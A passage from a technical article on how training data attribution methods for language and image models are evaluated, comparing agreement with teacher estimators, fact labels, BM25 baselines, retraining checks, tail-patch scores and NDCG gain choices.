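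EOGP came first among the compression methods in both tests. With 96 kilobytes per example, it had a higher LDS than any rival had with 1,536. With 384 kilobytes, it came close to uncompressed K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC. Uncompressed EK-FAC did best among the methods that can scale to billions of parameters, so Heo and colleagues made it the reference for OLMo 2.

So the same method scores best whether the reference is EK-FAC or retraining. To compare the rest of the order, Heo and colleagues computed two scores for each of 28 configurations on GPT-2 (25 combinations of compression method and budget, plus three uncompressed methods): its agreement with EK-FAC and its LDS. The Spearman correlation between the two scores was 0.95 when they measured agreement by NDCG@20, and 0.84 when they used rank correlation over the whole list.

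Without ties, a correlation of 0.95 over 28 configurations means that a configuration's positions in the two orders typically differ by 2.6 places (root mean square). At 0.84, they differ by 4.6 places. Agreement with EK-FAC can therefore separate good configurations from bad ones, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two with similar scores.

The 0.95 correlation may also slightly overstate how well the proxy works. EK-FAC is one of the 28 configurations and agrees with itself perfectly by definition. Many of the others are the same method at different storage budgets, and extra storage tends to improve both measures, so part of the correlation may simply reflect storage size. Computing the correlation within each budget would be more informative.

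All 28 configurations also compare gradients in some form, so they provide little evidence of how a method such as AirRep would score on agreement with EK-FAC. AirRep learned from measured effects and could predict the results of retraining well while ranking examples quite differently from EK-FAC.

OLMo 2's gradients are 13 to 385 times as long as GPT-2's, and the training data are conversations instead of encyclopedia articles. The GPT-2 result makes EK-FAC a sensible reference for OLMo 2, but nobody has checked this by retraining OLMo 2.

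### Influcoder: learning gradient similarity

EOGP still computes a gradient for every training example and every query. A student model can avoid this by learning to predict the scores of a slower estimator, its teacher, directly from the text or image.

Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026), in *Influcoder*, trained a text encoder in this way. The teacher's score for a training example p and a query q is the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

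score(p, q) = cos(∇ℓ(p), ∇ℓ(q))

They compute the gradients only for the parameters of LoRA adapters, small matrices added to a language model to fine-tune it without changing its original parameters. Kachler and colleagues left the inverse Hessian out of the formula because estimating it can be unstable. Omitting it can change the ranking. In the earlier two-parameter example, the influence function put B well ahead of A, but cosine similarity gives both 0.71.

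The student turns each text into a vector and uses the cosine between two vectors as its predicted score. Its training loss has two parts:

loss = α · (1 − Pearson correlation) + (1 − α) · KL divergence

The Pearson correlation compares all the predicted scores in a batch with the teacher's. For the second part, Kachler and colleagues convert the scores for each query into probabilities that favour the highest-scoring examples and measure how far the student's probabilities diverge from the teacher's. They set α to 0.5.

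For the main test, the teacher used gradients from Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and the student had 68 million parameters. After training on 3,000 examples and 1,500 queries, the student scored new examples 35 times faster than LoGra did on Qwen3-4B. With only 300 training samples, the student agreed with the teacher better than gradient methods run on smaller Qwen3 models did.

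The measure of agreement is unusual. Kachler and colleagues average each example's score over all 800 test queries and then compute a single Spearman correlation between the student's averages and the teacher's. Such a correlation can be perfect even if the student gets every individual query wrong:

| Training example | Teacher: query 1, query 2 | Teacher's average | Student: query 1, query 2 | Student's average |
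|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.4 |

Averaging works well for selecting training data for a whole set of tasks, but less well for tracing one answer to its source, which requires a separate ranking for each query.

The agreement also depends heavily on the kind of data. A student trained on one set of instruction-tuning examples had an average Spearman correlation of 0.60 with its teacher on examples from that set, but only 0.06 on general web text. An evaluation on held-out examples from the same dataset would not have revealed this drop.

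Kachler and colleagues also ran two tests that don't use the teacher's ranking. In one, each method had to find 66 toxic examples among about 10,000 conversations, in two versions of the dataset. In the other, each method had to search 5,473 candidates for the training sentences that state a given fact, for 66 queries. The target model was Pythia-1B.

| Method | Toxicity, first version (AUPRC) | Toxicity, second version (AUPRC) | Facts (recall at 50) | Facts (mean reciprocal rank) |
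|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influcoder | 0.646 | 0.714 | 0.460 | 0.830 |
| LESS | 0.659 | 0.758 | 0.499 | 0.767 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.631 | 0.689 | 0.493 | 0.836 |
| Encoder before training | 0.544 | 0.554 | 0.279 | 0.753 |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, and is 1 for a perfect ranking. LESS is an earlier method that uses the same kind of score as Influcoder's teacher. On toxicity, training closed most of the gap in AUPRC between the encoder and LESS. On facts, Influcoder had a higher mean reciprocal rank than LESS, though with 66 queries the difference could be due to chance. If the improvement is real, an evaluation that used LESS's rankings as the reference would have counted it as error.

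### Fast attribution for text-to-image models

In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) tested a student for image generators more rigorously, comparing it with both its teacher and retrained models.

The teacher, AbU+, makes the model unlearn the generated image in a single step and scores each training image by how much the model's loss on it rises. This takes over two hours per generated image for a training set of about 100,000 images.

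Wang and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's ranks, not its scores. For each of 4,900 generated pictures, they took the 10,000 training images that looked most similar and ranked them with AbU+. They divided each rank by 10,000, so the target runs from 0.0001 for the most influential image to 1 for the least. The student is a small network on top of two existing encoders, one for the image and one for its caption. The cosine between two of its vectors, after a learned rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, is the predicted rank. With π for the teacher's rank and p for the prediction, the loss for one pair is

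loss = −π · log(p) − (1 − π) · log(1 − p)

One in ten training images came from outside the 10,000 similar ones and had a rank of 1, so the student also learned to put unrelated images last.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement by marking the teacher's top 1,000 images as relevant and computing mean average precision, which averages the precision at the position of each relevant image. The student scored 0.724 on 110 new images, while a version trained by regression on the teacher's raw scores reached 0.009.

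They then removed the top images on each method's list, retrained the generator from scratch, and measured how much the loss on the original picture rose. The table gives the increase in thousandths.

| Images removed | Random choice | Encoders before training | Student | Teacher (AbU+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.51 | 4.88 | 5.28 | 5.83 |
| 1,000 | 3.46 | 5.55 | 6.44 | 7.13 |
| 4,000 | 3.47 | 8.02 | 9.35 | 10.70 |

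The student achieved 76 to 81% of the teacher's advantage over random removal and took 19 milliseconds per picture. The encoders already achieved 57 to 63% before training. These percentages are much easier to interpret than a mean average precision of 0.724 because they measure how removal affected the generator.

The teacher, AbU+, did not score best on every measure. Wang and colleagues also had the retrained models regenerate each picture and compared the pixels with the original. Removing the images chosen by D-TRAK, an influence-function method, changed the pictures slightly more than removing those chosen by AbU+, although the differences were within the standard errors.

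For Stable Diffusion, whose training set has hundreds of millions of images, Wang and colleagues could not feasibly retrain the model and reported only agreement with AbU+. They also had to run a coarser version of AbU+, which averaged over 4,000 random samples of noise and timestep in the unlearning step, compared with 50,000 for the smaller model, and measured the loss on each training image at 10 timesteps instead of 20.

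On this model, the teacher's scores reflected the prompt's text more than the generated image's appearance. For a prompt that mentioned magical owls, both teacher and student retrieved scenes full of owls, although the generated image contained none. The owl images may have shaped the output through the caption, or AbU+ may give too much weight to matching words. Agreement between student and teacher does not show which explanation is right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a student takes on its teacher's failure modes, and they leave open whether these attributions reflect true influence.

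TIDE, a newer student model from *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), learns from the diffusion model's internal activations instead of separate encoders, but its target is still another attribution method's ranking.

### Why a better method can lose points

In a small example of this circularity, three training documents, A, B and C, have true effects of 3, 2 and 1 on some output. The teacher overrates C, perhaps because C's gradient is unusually large, and ranks the documents C, A, B. An evaluator who uses this ranking as the reference gives C, A and B grades of 2, 1 and 0, and uses those grades directly as the gains in NDCG.

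| Method | Ranking | NDCG@3 against the teacher | NDCG@3 against the true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the teacher | C, A, B | 1.000 | 0.670 |
| Corrects the teacher | A, B, C | 0.760 | 1.000 |
| Copies the mistake and adds another | C, B, A | 0.950 | 0.620 |

The method that gets everything right comes last against the teacher. The method that reverses the true order completely scores 0.950.

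If the student was also trained on the teacher's scores, it has learned to repeat the teacher's predictable errors. It may overrate all documents of C's type, and this will raise its score on the held-out test because the teacher overrates them there too. The student can't predict the teacher's random errors, so it may average them out and become more accurate than the teacher, but the evaluation counts that improvement as disagreement.

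Search engine researchers have met this problem when using language models instead of people to grade documents. Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that no system can score higher than the grader that supplied the answer key. He adds that grading and retrieving documents are the same task, so the score measures how similar the system is to the grader.

He had seen an extreme version in 2001, when he and two colleagues replaced human judgments with random picks from the documents the competing systems had returned. The best systems then looked like the worst, because the random picks favoured documents that many systems had found, while the best systems also found documents the others missed. A reference that reflects what current attribution methods have in common could penalise an unusually good method in the same way.

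### When agreement is the right test

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) raises the question of why a model trusted to judge search results shouldn't do the ranking itself. Its answer is that the judge can be too slow or expensive for everyday use, while the system it grades has to be small and fast. EK-FAC is also impractical for everyday use, because it would require storing 62 gigabytes for every training conversation.

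To test a claim about compression, we need to measure agreement with the original estimator. EOGP is supposed to return the scores that full gradients would give. If it returned different scores that predicted the results of retraining better, it would be a welcome new estimator, but not a faithful compression of the old one.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) shows in controlled experiments that disagreement between two influence rankings measures approximation error only if both rankings estimate the effect of the same change to training on the same model behaviour.

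Heo and colleagues tested one-bit storage on GPT-2 over 481 queries. For each method, they kept the projection fixed and compared the influence scores from 16-bit coordinates with those from one-bit coordinates. At 96 kilobytes, the median correlation was 0.919 for EOGP and −0.355 for one version of LoGra. One-bit storage therefore preserved the EOGP scores but not the LoGra scores, whether or not the 16-bit scores reflected causal influence.

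The comparison with EK-FAC on OLMo 2 is harder to interpret for the rival methods because they estimate curvature after compressing the gradients. Their disagreement with EK-FAC reflects both the information lost in compression and a different curvature estimate, which could in principle be more accurate than EK-FAC's.

Agreement supports a claim about influence only if the teacher is itself accurate. For Spearman correlations this has a precise form. If the student's ranking correlates with the teacher's at r, and the teacher's with the true ranking at t, then the student's correlation with the true ranking lies within

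r·t ± √((1 − r²)(1 − t²))

| Student and teacher (r) | Teacher and truth (t) | Student and truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | −0.15 to 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.16 to 0.43 |

A correlation of 0.90 between student and teacher guarantees a fairly good student only if the teacher is accurate. If the teacher is poor, the correlation guarantees almost nothing, and copying more closely only brings the student nearer to the teacher's low accuracy.

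The value of t has to come from a test in the same setting, because it can vary between settings. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence methods ranked those sentences highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but the proportion of relevant examples varied with the pattern or fact, the model size and the method. Sindlinger and colleagues also found no clear benefit from the correction that turns K-FAC into EK-FAC, whereas EK-FAC was the best reference in Heo and colleagues' GPT-2 tests.

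By this standard, there is good support for Wang and colleagues' student on the smaller image generator, where they tested both teacher and student by retraining, and for EOGP on GPT-2. On Stable Diffusion and OLMo 2, the evidence supports the claim that these methods quickly reproduce the rankings of AbU+ and EK-FAC, respectively. Kachler and colleagues did not compare Influcoder or its teacher with retrained models, so the evidence for Influcoder as an attribution method comes from the toxicity and fact labels.

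## Reference rankings built from labels of fact or topic

An evaluator can also build a reference ranking from the content of the training texts, without retraining a model or running a second estimator. If the query is a model's claim that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, she gives a relevance grade of 1 to every training text that states this fact and 0 to every other text. She could compute NDCG from these grades, but researchers who use such labels often report precision, recall or mean reciprocal rank.

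### Fact tracing and the BM25 baseline

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built the first quantitative benchmark for this task, which they call fact tracing. They wanted to be certain where a model had learned each fact, so their method is to find facts that a pretrained language model doesn't know, fine-tune it on sentences that state those facts until it has memorised them, and count those sentences as the correct answers.

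Akyürek and colleagues applied the recipe to real facts in FTRACE-TREX, the benchmark that Yu and colleagues later used for their removal tests. The training sentences come from encyclopedia abstracts, with annotations that list the facts in each sentence. Akyürek and colleagues turned each sentence into fill-in-the-blank exercises by masking the subject or object of a fact. Each query is a short template sentence with a blank, written for one fact. A training sentence is correct for a query if its annotations include the queried fact.

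The benchmark has 1.56 million training exercises and 31,479 queries, with an average of 83 correct exercises per query. Several exercises can come from one sentence, so each sentence gets the highest score among its exercises. The metrics are recall at 10 and mean reciprocal rank. If 40 sentences state the same correct fact, for example, recall at 10 can't exceed 0.25, but the reciprocal rank is 1 if any of them ranks first.

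Akyürek and colleagues compared TracIn and representation similarity with BM25, a standard formula for searching documents by the words they share with a query. In its usual form, BM25 gives a text d this score for a query q:

BM25(q, d) = Σ idf(w) · tf · (k₁ + 1) / (tf + k₁ · (1 − b + b · L))

The sum runs over the words w in the query. The weight idf(w) is larger for rarer words, tf is the number of times w occurs in the text, and L is the length of the text divided by the average length. The constant k₁, commonly 1.2, controls how quickly repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b, commonly 0.75, controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long texts.

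BM25's formula does not depend on the language model, yet BM25 beat every attribution method on FTRACE-TREX. This held even after Akyürek and colleagues had tuned the choice of checkpoints and layers and adapted TracIn to their training optimiser.

Akyürek and colleagues point out two features of the benchmark that favour BM25. The template queries and the encyclopedia sentences share many words. The model may also have learned many of the facts, or nearly learned them, before fine-tuning. In that case the labelled sentences changed the model little, and an accurate attribution method would not necessarily rank them highly. They call this problem saturation. The annotations also miss indirect sources, such as a sentence saying that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu when the query is about Hawaii.

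A second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, is meant to remove these problems by using 5,000 invented entities that no model could have known. Each entity has several names ("entity-4" may also appear as "IV-entity"), and the relations between entities are also worded in several ways. The attribution methods were much more competitive with BM25 on this dataset, especially when the wording varied. So part of BM25's lead on real facts came from how the benchmark was built.

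### Controls for shared wording and topic

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for large language models with three applications: selecting training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. The selection task trains models on the chosen data and tests them. The other two compare a method's highest-ranked examples with labels.

For fact tracing, the training set mixes texts that support the queried facts with texts that don't. Jiao and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks reward detecting shared words, so they add a version in which paraphrasing reduces this overlap. For example, a text might call Warsaw "the seat of the Polish government", sharing only the city's name with the query. BM25 then loses much of its advantage, but a method that recognises similar meanings can still find the text without any information about what the model learned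 from it.

In the toxicity task, each example is labelled by the dataset it came from. Fewer than 100 unsafe examples are mixed with 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version adds conversations in which the assistant safely refuses a toxic request. These resemble the unsafe examples in subject and style, so a method that detects only the topic will flag both. The attribution methods did substantially worse on this version, which suggests that topic detection accounted for part of their success on the easier one.

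Jiao and colleagues also checked these labels against model behaviour. Models trained with the unsafe examples behaved unsafely more often than models trained on the ordinary conversations alone. The unsafe examples therefore had an effect as a group, though this doesn't establish the effect of any one of them.

Across the three applications, no method was consistently best, and the results sometimes depended on details of the evaluation. In some applications, baselines that do no attribution, such as a language model that classifies texts, matched or beat the attribution methods. Such a classifier may be enough for a developer who only wants to clean a dataset, and the labels are then the right test. But it can't explain why a model gave a toxic answer, because it would flag the same texts regardless of what that model had learned from them.

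### Stating a fact and teaching it

The main objection to these reference rankings is that a text can state a fact even if the model didn't learn the fact from it. The model can also learn something it needs for an answer from a text that never states the fact.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model whose pretraining data already included the capital of Poland many times. The query is "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", and the fine-tuning data contain five texts. The BM25 scores use the constants above and assumed word weights of 7 for "Warsaw", 5 for "Poland" and 4 for "capital", and they ignore the small words. Text B is twice the average length, and the others are of average length. The last column gives an invented leave-one-out effect, which is the drop in the log-probability of "Warsaw".

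| Training text | States the fact | BM25 score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Warsaw is the capital of Poland." | Yes | 16.0 | 0.00 |
| B: a longer sentence about Warsaw, the capital of Poland | Yes | 11.4 | 0.05 |
| C: "The capital of Hungary is Budapest." | No | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| D: "The talks in Warsaw ended on Friday." | No | 7.0 | 0.25 |
| E: a recipe for pancakes | No | 0.0 | 0.00 |

Texts A and B contribute almost nothing to the model's answer, because the model had already learned the fact. Text C trained it to complete sentences of this form with a city name, and text D made "Warsaw" a more likely word. BM25 ranks A, B and D highest, while a perfect attribution method would rank C, D and B highest.

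| Method | NDCG@3 against the fact labels | NDCG@3 against the effects |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.000 | 0.269 |
| Perfect attribution | 0.307 | 1.000 |

Tyler Chang and colleagues found a milder version of this reversal in a real language model. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), they introduced TrackStar, an influence-function method that estimates curvature from compressed gradients and scales all gradients to the same length. BM25 was better than TrackStar at retrieving training passages that state the queried fact, but training the model again on the passages TrackStar retrieved raised the probability of the answer more.

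A poor score against fact labels is therefore hard to interpret. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 result for models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases. The labels alone can't show whether the influence estimates missed important documents or the models relied mainly on documents that don't state the fact.

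### The tail-patch score

Chang and colleagues' measure of influence is the tail-patch score, which takes far less compute than retraining. For one query, it works as follows:

1. Take the k training examples that the attribution method ranks highest.
2. Starting from the finished model, take one more training step on these examples.
3. Measure how much the probability of the queried output rises.

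The evaluator averages the result over queries. In the original version, each of the k examples gets a separate training step from the same finished model. *LoRIF* puts all k examples into a single step, which is faster for large models, but the evaluator can't tell which of them raised the probability.

The score is closely related to gradient similarity. If the training step is plain gradient descent with a small learning rate η, then

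change in the query's loss ≈ −η · (average inner product of the query's gradient with the gradients of the k examples)

Gradient similarity ranks examples by exactly these inner products, but it didn't get the highest tail-patch score in *LoRIF*'s experiments on OLMo-3-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. It scored 0.411%, while LoGra, which adds a curvature correction, scored 0.546% at the same storage. The approximation may fail to predict this order because of the gradient compression, the optimiser or the step size.

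*LoRIF* also compares tail-patch scores with LDS on GPT2-small, where retraining is feasible. Across gradient methods at different storage sizes, the relationship between the two measures was nearly linear. Representation similarity, which doesn't use gradients, deviated most from it. This supports using tail-patch scores to compare gradient methods with one another, but gives less reason to trust them when one of the methods doesn't use gradients.

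Even an exact tail-patch score doesn't measure what an example did during training. If an evaluator writes a new sentence stating that Warsaw is the capital of Poland and trains the finished model on it, the probability of "Warsaw" may well rise, which would give the sentence a good score although it was never in the training data. But if the original training texts taught the fact so well that the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.98, another step on those texts can add at most 0.02. Queries on which the model is unsure have more room to improve and can dominate the average.

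The tail-patch score also depends on the size of the training step. Chang and colleagues recommend keeping the settings of the original training run, but this is impractical for models trained on thousands of GPUs with very large batches. *LoRIF* therefore sets the learning rate by hand, at 10⁻⁵ with eight examples for OLMo-3-7B and 3 × 10⁻⁶ with 48 examples for Apertus-70B. With such settings, scores can be compared between methods on the same model, but not between models.

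### Judged relevance and tail-patch scores on OLMo-3-7B

Language models can supply relevance labels when no dataset lists the facts in each text. *LoRIF* used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge training examples retrieved for 1,000 OLMo-3-7B responses from the 2.2 million conversations used to fine-tune that model. Each prompt contained the query and a method's top-ranked example, both cut to 2,000 characters, but no influence scores. Haiku graded relevance from 1 (completely irrelevant) to 5 (a nearly identical problem or task), with 3 for the same broad topic.

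| Method | Judged relevance of the first example | Tail-patch score of the first eight |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 2.83 | 0.144% |
| LoGra | 2.49 | 0.546% |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.986% |

The examples chosen by representation similarity looked more relevant than LoGra's, but training on them raised the probability of the response only about a quarter as much. Choosing between the two methods by judged relevance would therefore mean picking the one with the weaker measured effect.

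This is only one reversal among three methods, and LoRIF came first on both measures. On Apertus-70B, LoRIF also beat LoGra on both relevance and tail-patch score. The two columns cover different sets of examples, because the judge graded only the first item on each list. Measuring both quantities for the same individual examples would show more about how well relevance predicts influence.

Retraining experiments provide separate evidence against representation similarity, which had an LDS of 0.010 on GPT2-small, compared with 0.312 for LoGra at its highest storage setting. The version tested compares only the final layer's activations at the last token, so the result may not apply to embeddings designed for search.

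A relevance judge can miss influential training examples that are on a different topic from the query, as one conversation in the OLMo data illustrates. The user asks for a hostile monologue about a minority group, framed as fiction from an alternate future. The assistant notes the safety concern, adds a disclaimer, and complies. LoGra and LoRIF both ranked this conversation first for many queries on other sensitive subjects, including the psychological effects of verbal abuse and a case of legal negligence. Representation similarity instead found examples on the same topics as the queries, but these had much lower tail-patch scores.

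*LoRIF* suggests that the model learned to comply while adding a disclaimer, and then did the same on other subjects. A judge who compares topics would give the conversation a low grade for most of these queries. If the explanation is right, that grade would lower the methods' scores for finding an important cause. Retraining without the conversation, or with a refusal in its place, would test the explanation directly.

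### Checking the labels by retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues used their pairs of models to check whether a model had learned a property from the sentences that have it, before they scored any attribution method. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Find every training sentence with a certain property, for example a reflexive pronoun such as "himself", and set these sentences aside.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another, with the same starting parameters, on the corpus without these sentences.
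3. Keep a query only if the full model gives the correct sentence a higher probability than its incorrect counterpart and the other model doesn't.
4. Compute the precision at 10, counting training sentences with the property as relevant.

For the grammatical properties, the models had 125 or 356 million parameters, and the full corpora ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. A parser annotated the grammar of each sentence, and filters used these annotations to select the sentences to remove. The test sentences were pairs differing in a single grammatical feature, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of the models trained on the largest corpus.

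| Property | Correct and incorrect sentence | Full corpus | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" / "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| Negative polarity items | "I'm not playing anymore" / "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | "There are few cars" / "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Wh-islands (question word order) | "Which girls ran?" / "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% |

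Removing the sentences with reflexives reduced accuracy on reflexives to chance, so the full model must have learned the pattern largely from those sentences. The quantifier result is weaker, and Sindlinger and colleagues think this is because the filter missed some sentences and the pattern is easy to learn.

If a method scores poorly against labels alone, it may have failed, or the model may have learned the property from other training data. The retraining check makes the second explanation much less likely. It also drops queries that the model could answer just as well without the labelled sentences, so methods get no credit for ranking those sentences highly.

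The check removed many of the factual queries. These were multiple-choice questions about relations such as capitals and birthplaces, with three wordings per fact. Sindlinger and colleagues counted a fact as learned only if the model answered all three correctly. They trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on the 3,221 facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten training sentences. It had learned 20.5% of them, or about 660. Before training a second model, they removed every sentence that mentioned both entities of a learned fact. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the entities, unless that entity was very common.

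The second model failed on 261 of the facts that the first had learned. It still answered the other 400 or so (about 60%) correctly, although by the labels alone, the removed sentences would count as the source of every one. Some of these answers may have come from sentences that the filter missed because they used a different name for an entity. The model may also have guessed some correctly from the options, since a question about a French city makes some answers far more likely than others. In either case, the sentences labelled as stating the fact weren't necessary for the answer.

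### What influence methods found

Sindlinger and colleagues tested gradient similarity, a version of TrackStar and K-FAC on a sample of 5 million training sentences. For each pair of test sentences, they ranked the training sentences by a contrast:

contrast(z) = score(z, correct sentence) − score(z, incorrect sentence)

For "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", the subtraction cancels the influence that both sentences share, such as influence from texts about boys or injuries. The remainder should reflect the grammatical difference. The table gives precision at 10 for the largest corpus.

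| Property | Queries kept | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Negative polarity items | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Wh-islands | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC was best on all four properties. On facts, TrackStar did slightly better than K-FAC, but precision was at most 26% for the Wikipedia model and 35% for a model trained on the other corpus.

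These numbers depend on how the retraining check scores sentences. Dividing each sentence's log-probability by its length changed which queries passed. K-FAC's precision rose from 30.3% to 46.2% on reflexives and fell from 50.9% to 27.5% on negative polarity items, with only eight queries left. The order of the three methods stayed the same, so their ranking is more secure than any single percentage.

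BM25 scored 100% on reflexives. The two test sentences differ only in the pronoun, so contrasting them reduces BM25 to little more than a search for that pronoun. A method that ignores the model can therefore still get a perfect score after the retraining check, because the check selects the queries but doesn't change which sentences count as correct. BM25 matched the best influence method on wh-islands but did worse on the other properties and on facts.

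The contrast also hurt BM25 on facts. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the shared words cancel and leave only "France" against "Germany", so BM25 favours any sentence about France. It did substantially better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone. Ranking this way is also closer to how people use attribution, since a developer tracing an answer usually has no matching wrong answer to subtract. It made little difference to the influence methods on quantifiers, wh-islands and facts, but the influence methods needed the contrast for reflexives and negative polarity items.

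Another comparison does test whether the influence scores depend on what the model learned. K-FAC's precision was nearly always higher on queries that passed the retraining check than on those that failed it, including under stricter definitions of learning. A method that only matched text should not do better on the queries that passed, unless they were also easier to match. However, the difference was small for reflexives and wh-islands.

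### Influential sentences without the property

Many of the sentences in the top ten that counted as errors were still related to the query. For the query "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" counts as an error because it has no reflexive pronoun, but it also links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. For negative polarity items, some retrieved sentences contained only a negation. Sindlinger and colleagues found that such partial cues accounted for most of the apparent errors on the grammatical properties.

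For facts in the Wikipedia model, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned both entities, while 66% mentioned just one. Others expressed the same relation for a different entity, like the Budapest sentence in the earlier example. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text a large weight. The fragments look like errors of the method, but the sentences with one entity could be real influences.

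The scoring for facts counts a sentence as correct only if it mentions both entities, but the retraining check also removed many sentences that mention only one. The second model may have lost a fact partly because those sentences were missing, yet a method that finds them gets no credit. The precision of 26% may therefore understate the share of retrieved sentences that mattered.

A similar problem affects every label checked in this way. Removing all the sentences with reflexives shows that the model needed at least some of them. It doesn't show that each one contributed, so a method gets the same credit for a sentence that had no effect as for one that had a large effect. It also doesn't rule out contributions from the sentences left in the corpus, which count as wrong under the label. The model may have needed both the reflexives and the partial cues.

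Sindlinger and colleagues chose properties that should depend on specific sentences, but they acknowledge that a model can also acquire a property by combining different kinds of evidence. They cite a 2024 experiment by Misra and Mahowald, who removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus. A model trained on the remaining text still learned to handle such phrases from related constructions.

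The retraining check also used a single random seed for each corpus size, and the two models were trained on their data in different orders, so a borderline query could pass or fail by chance. Each question has only two options, so a model that has lost the pattern will still answer about half of them correctly. This may explain why only 354 of the roughly 750 reflexive pairs that the full model got right passed the check, even though the second model's accuracy was at chance.

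## How influence becomes relevance grades

A fact label is already a relevance grade, because a text either states the fact or doesn't. Retraining and influence estimators produce signed numbers, such as the scores of 40, 12 and −1 for horses, deer and ships in the earlier example. The evaluator must convert these numbers into gains before computing NDCG. Papers often describe this step only in an appendix, although it can change which of two methods scores higher.

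### Four kinds of gain

The table shows four choices for a pool of ten items and a cutoff of k = 3. The raw influences in the last row are invented.

| Gain | How the evaluator sets it | Gains of the items ranked 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 10th in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 for the reference's first k items, 0 for the rest | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| Linear | Grade = 11 − reference rank, and the gain is the grade | 10, 9, 8, 1 |
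| Exponential | Same grade, but the gain is 2^grade − 1 | 1,023, 511, 255, 1 |
| Raw | The influence itself | 10, 1, 0.9, 0.2 |

Heo and colleagues use binary gain for their NDCG@20 on OLMo 2. Murata and colleagues give the exponential formula for GUDA. They grade the groups by rank instead of by ELBO difference "for robustness", probably so that one extreme difference can't dominate the score.

Järvelin and Kekäläinen originally proposed linear gain. Scikit-learn's *ndcg_score* function uses the true scores as gains, so an evaluator gets raw gain if she passes it influences and linear gain if she passes it rank-based grades. To reproduce the exponential formula, she has to convert the grades before passing them in.

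Theory doesn't settle whether the gain should be linear or exponential. The theorem of Chowdhury and colleagues allows any gain that never falls as the grade rises, and they give both as examples. The choice matters only when there are more than two grades. With binary grades, as *Learning to rank for uplift modeling* (2020) notes, the two gains are identical, because 2¹ − 1 = 1 and 2⁰ − 1 = 0.

### Two lists that change places

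Suppose two methods rank ten groups of training data by influence. Method A's top three are the groups that the reference ranks 1st, 10th and 9th, so it finds the most influential group but follows it with the two least influential. Method B's top three are the groups that the reference ranks 2nd, 3rd and 4th, so it misses the most influential group but finds the next three.

With exponential gain, the totals are:

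- Ideal: 1,023 + 511 × 0.631 + 255 × 0.5 = 1,472.9
- A: 1,023 + 1 × 0.631 + 3 × 0.5 = 1,025.1, so NDCG@3 = 0.696
- B: 511 + 255 × 0.631 + 127 × 0.5 = 735.4, so NDCG@3 = 0.499

With linear gain, they are:

- Ideal: 10 + 9 × 0.631 + 8 × 0.5 = 19.68
- A: 10 + 1 × 0.631 + 2 × 0.5 = 11.63, so NDCG@3 = 0.591
- B: 9 + 8 × 0.631 + 7 × 0.5 = 17.55, so NDCG@3 = 0.892

| Gain | A (1st, 10th, 9th) | B (2nd, 3rd, 4th) | First item's share of the ideal total |
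|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.469 | 0.765 | 47% |
| Linear | 0.591 | 0.892 | 51% |
| Exponential | 0.696 | 0.499 | 69% |

A scores higher than B with exponential gain and lower with the other two. A is the lowest-scoring possible list that starts with the main source, and B is the highest-scoring possible list that omits it. So with exponential gain and k = 3, every list that starts with the main source scores higher than every list that omits it.

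The exponential formula produces much larger differences in gain here than in search. With the document grades of 0 to 5 described in *Learning to rank for uplift modeling*, the best document has 31 times the gain of a marginal one. When the grades are ranks, the first of ten groups has 1,023 times the gain of the last, and for GUDA's 16 art styles the ratio is 65,535. Each item has about twice the gain of the next, however much their measured influences differ. Raising k hardly reduces the first item's share, which would still be about 65% of the ideal total at k = 20. In a pool of more than 1,023 items, the top gain is too large to store in the usual double-precision format.

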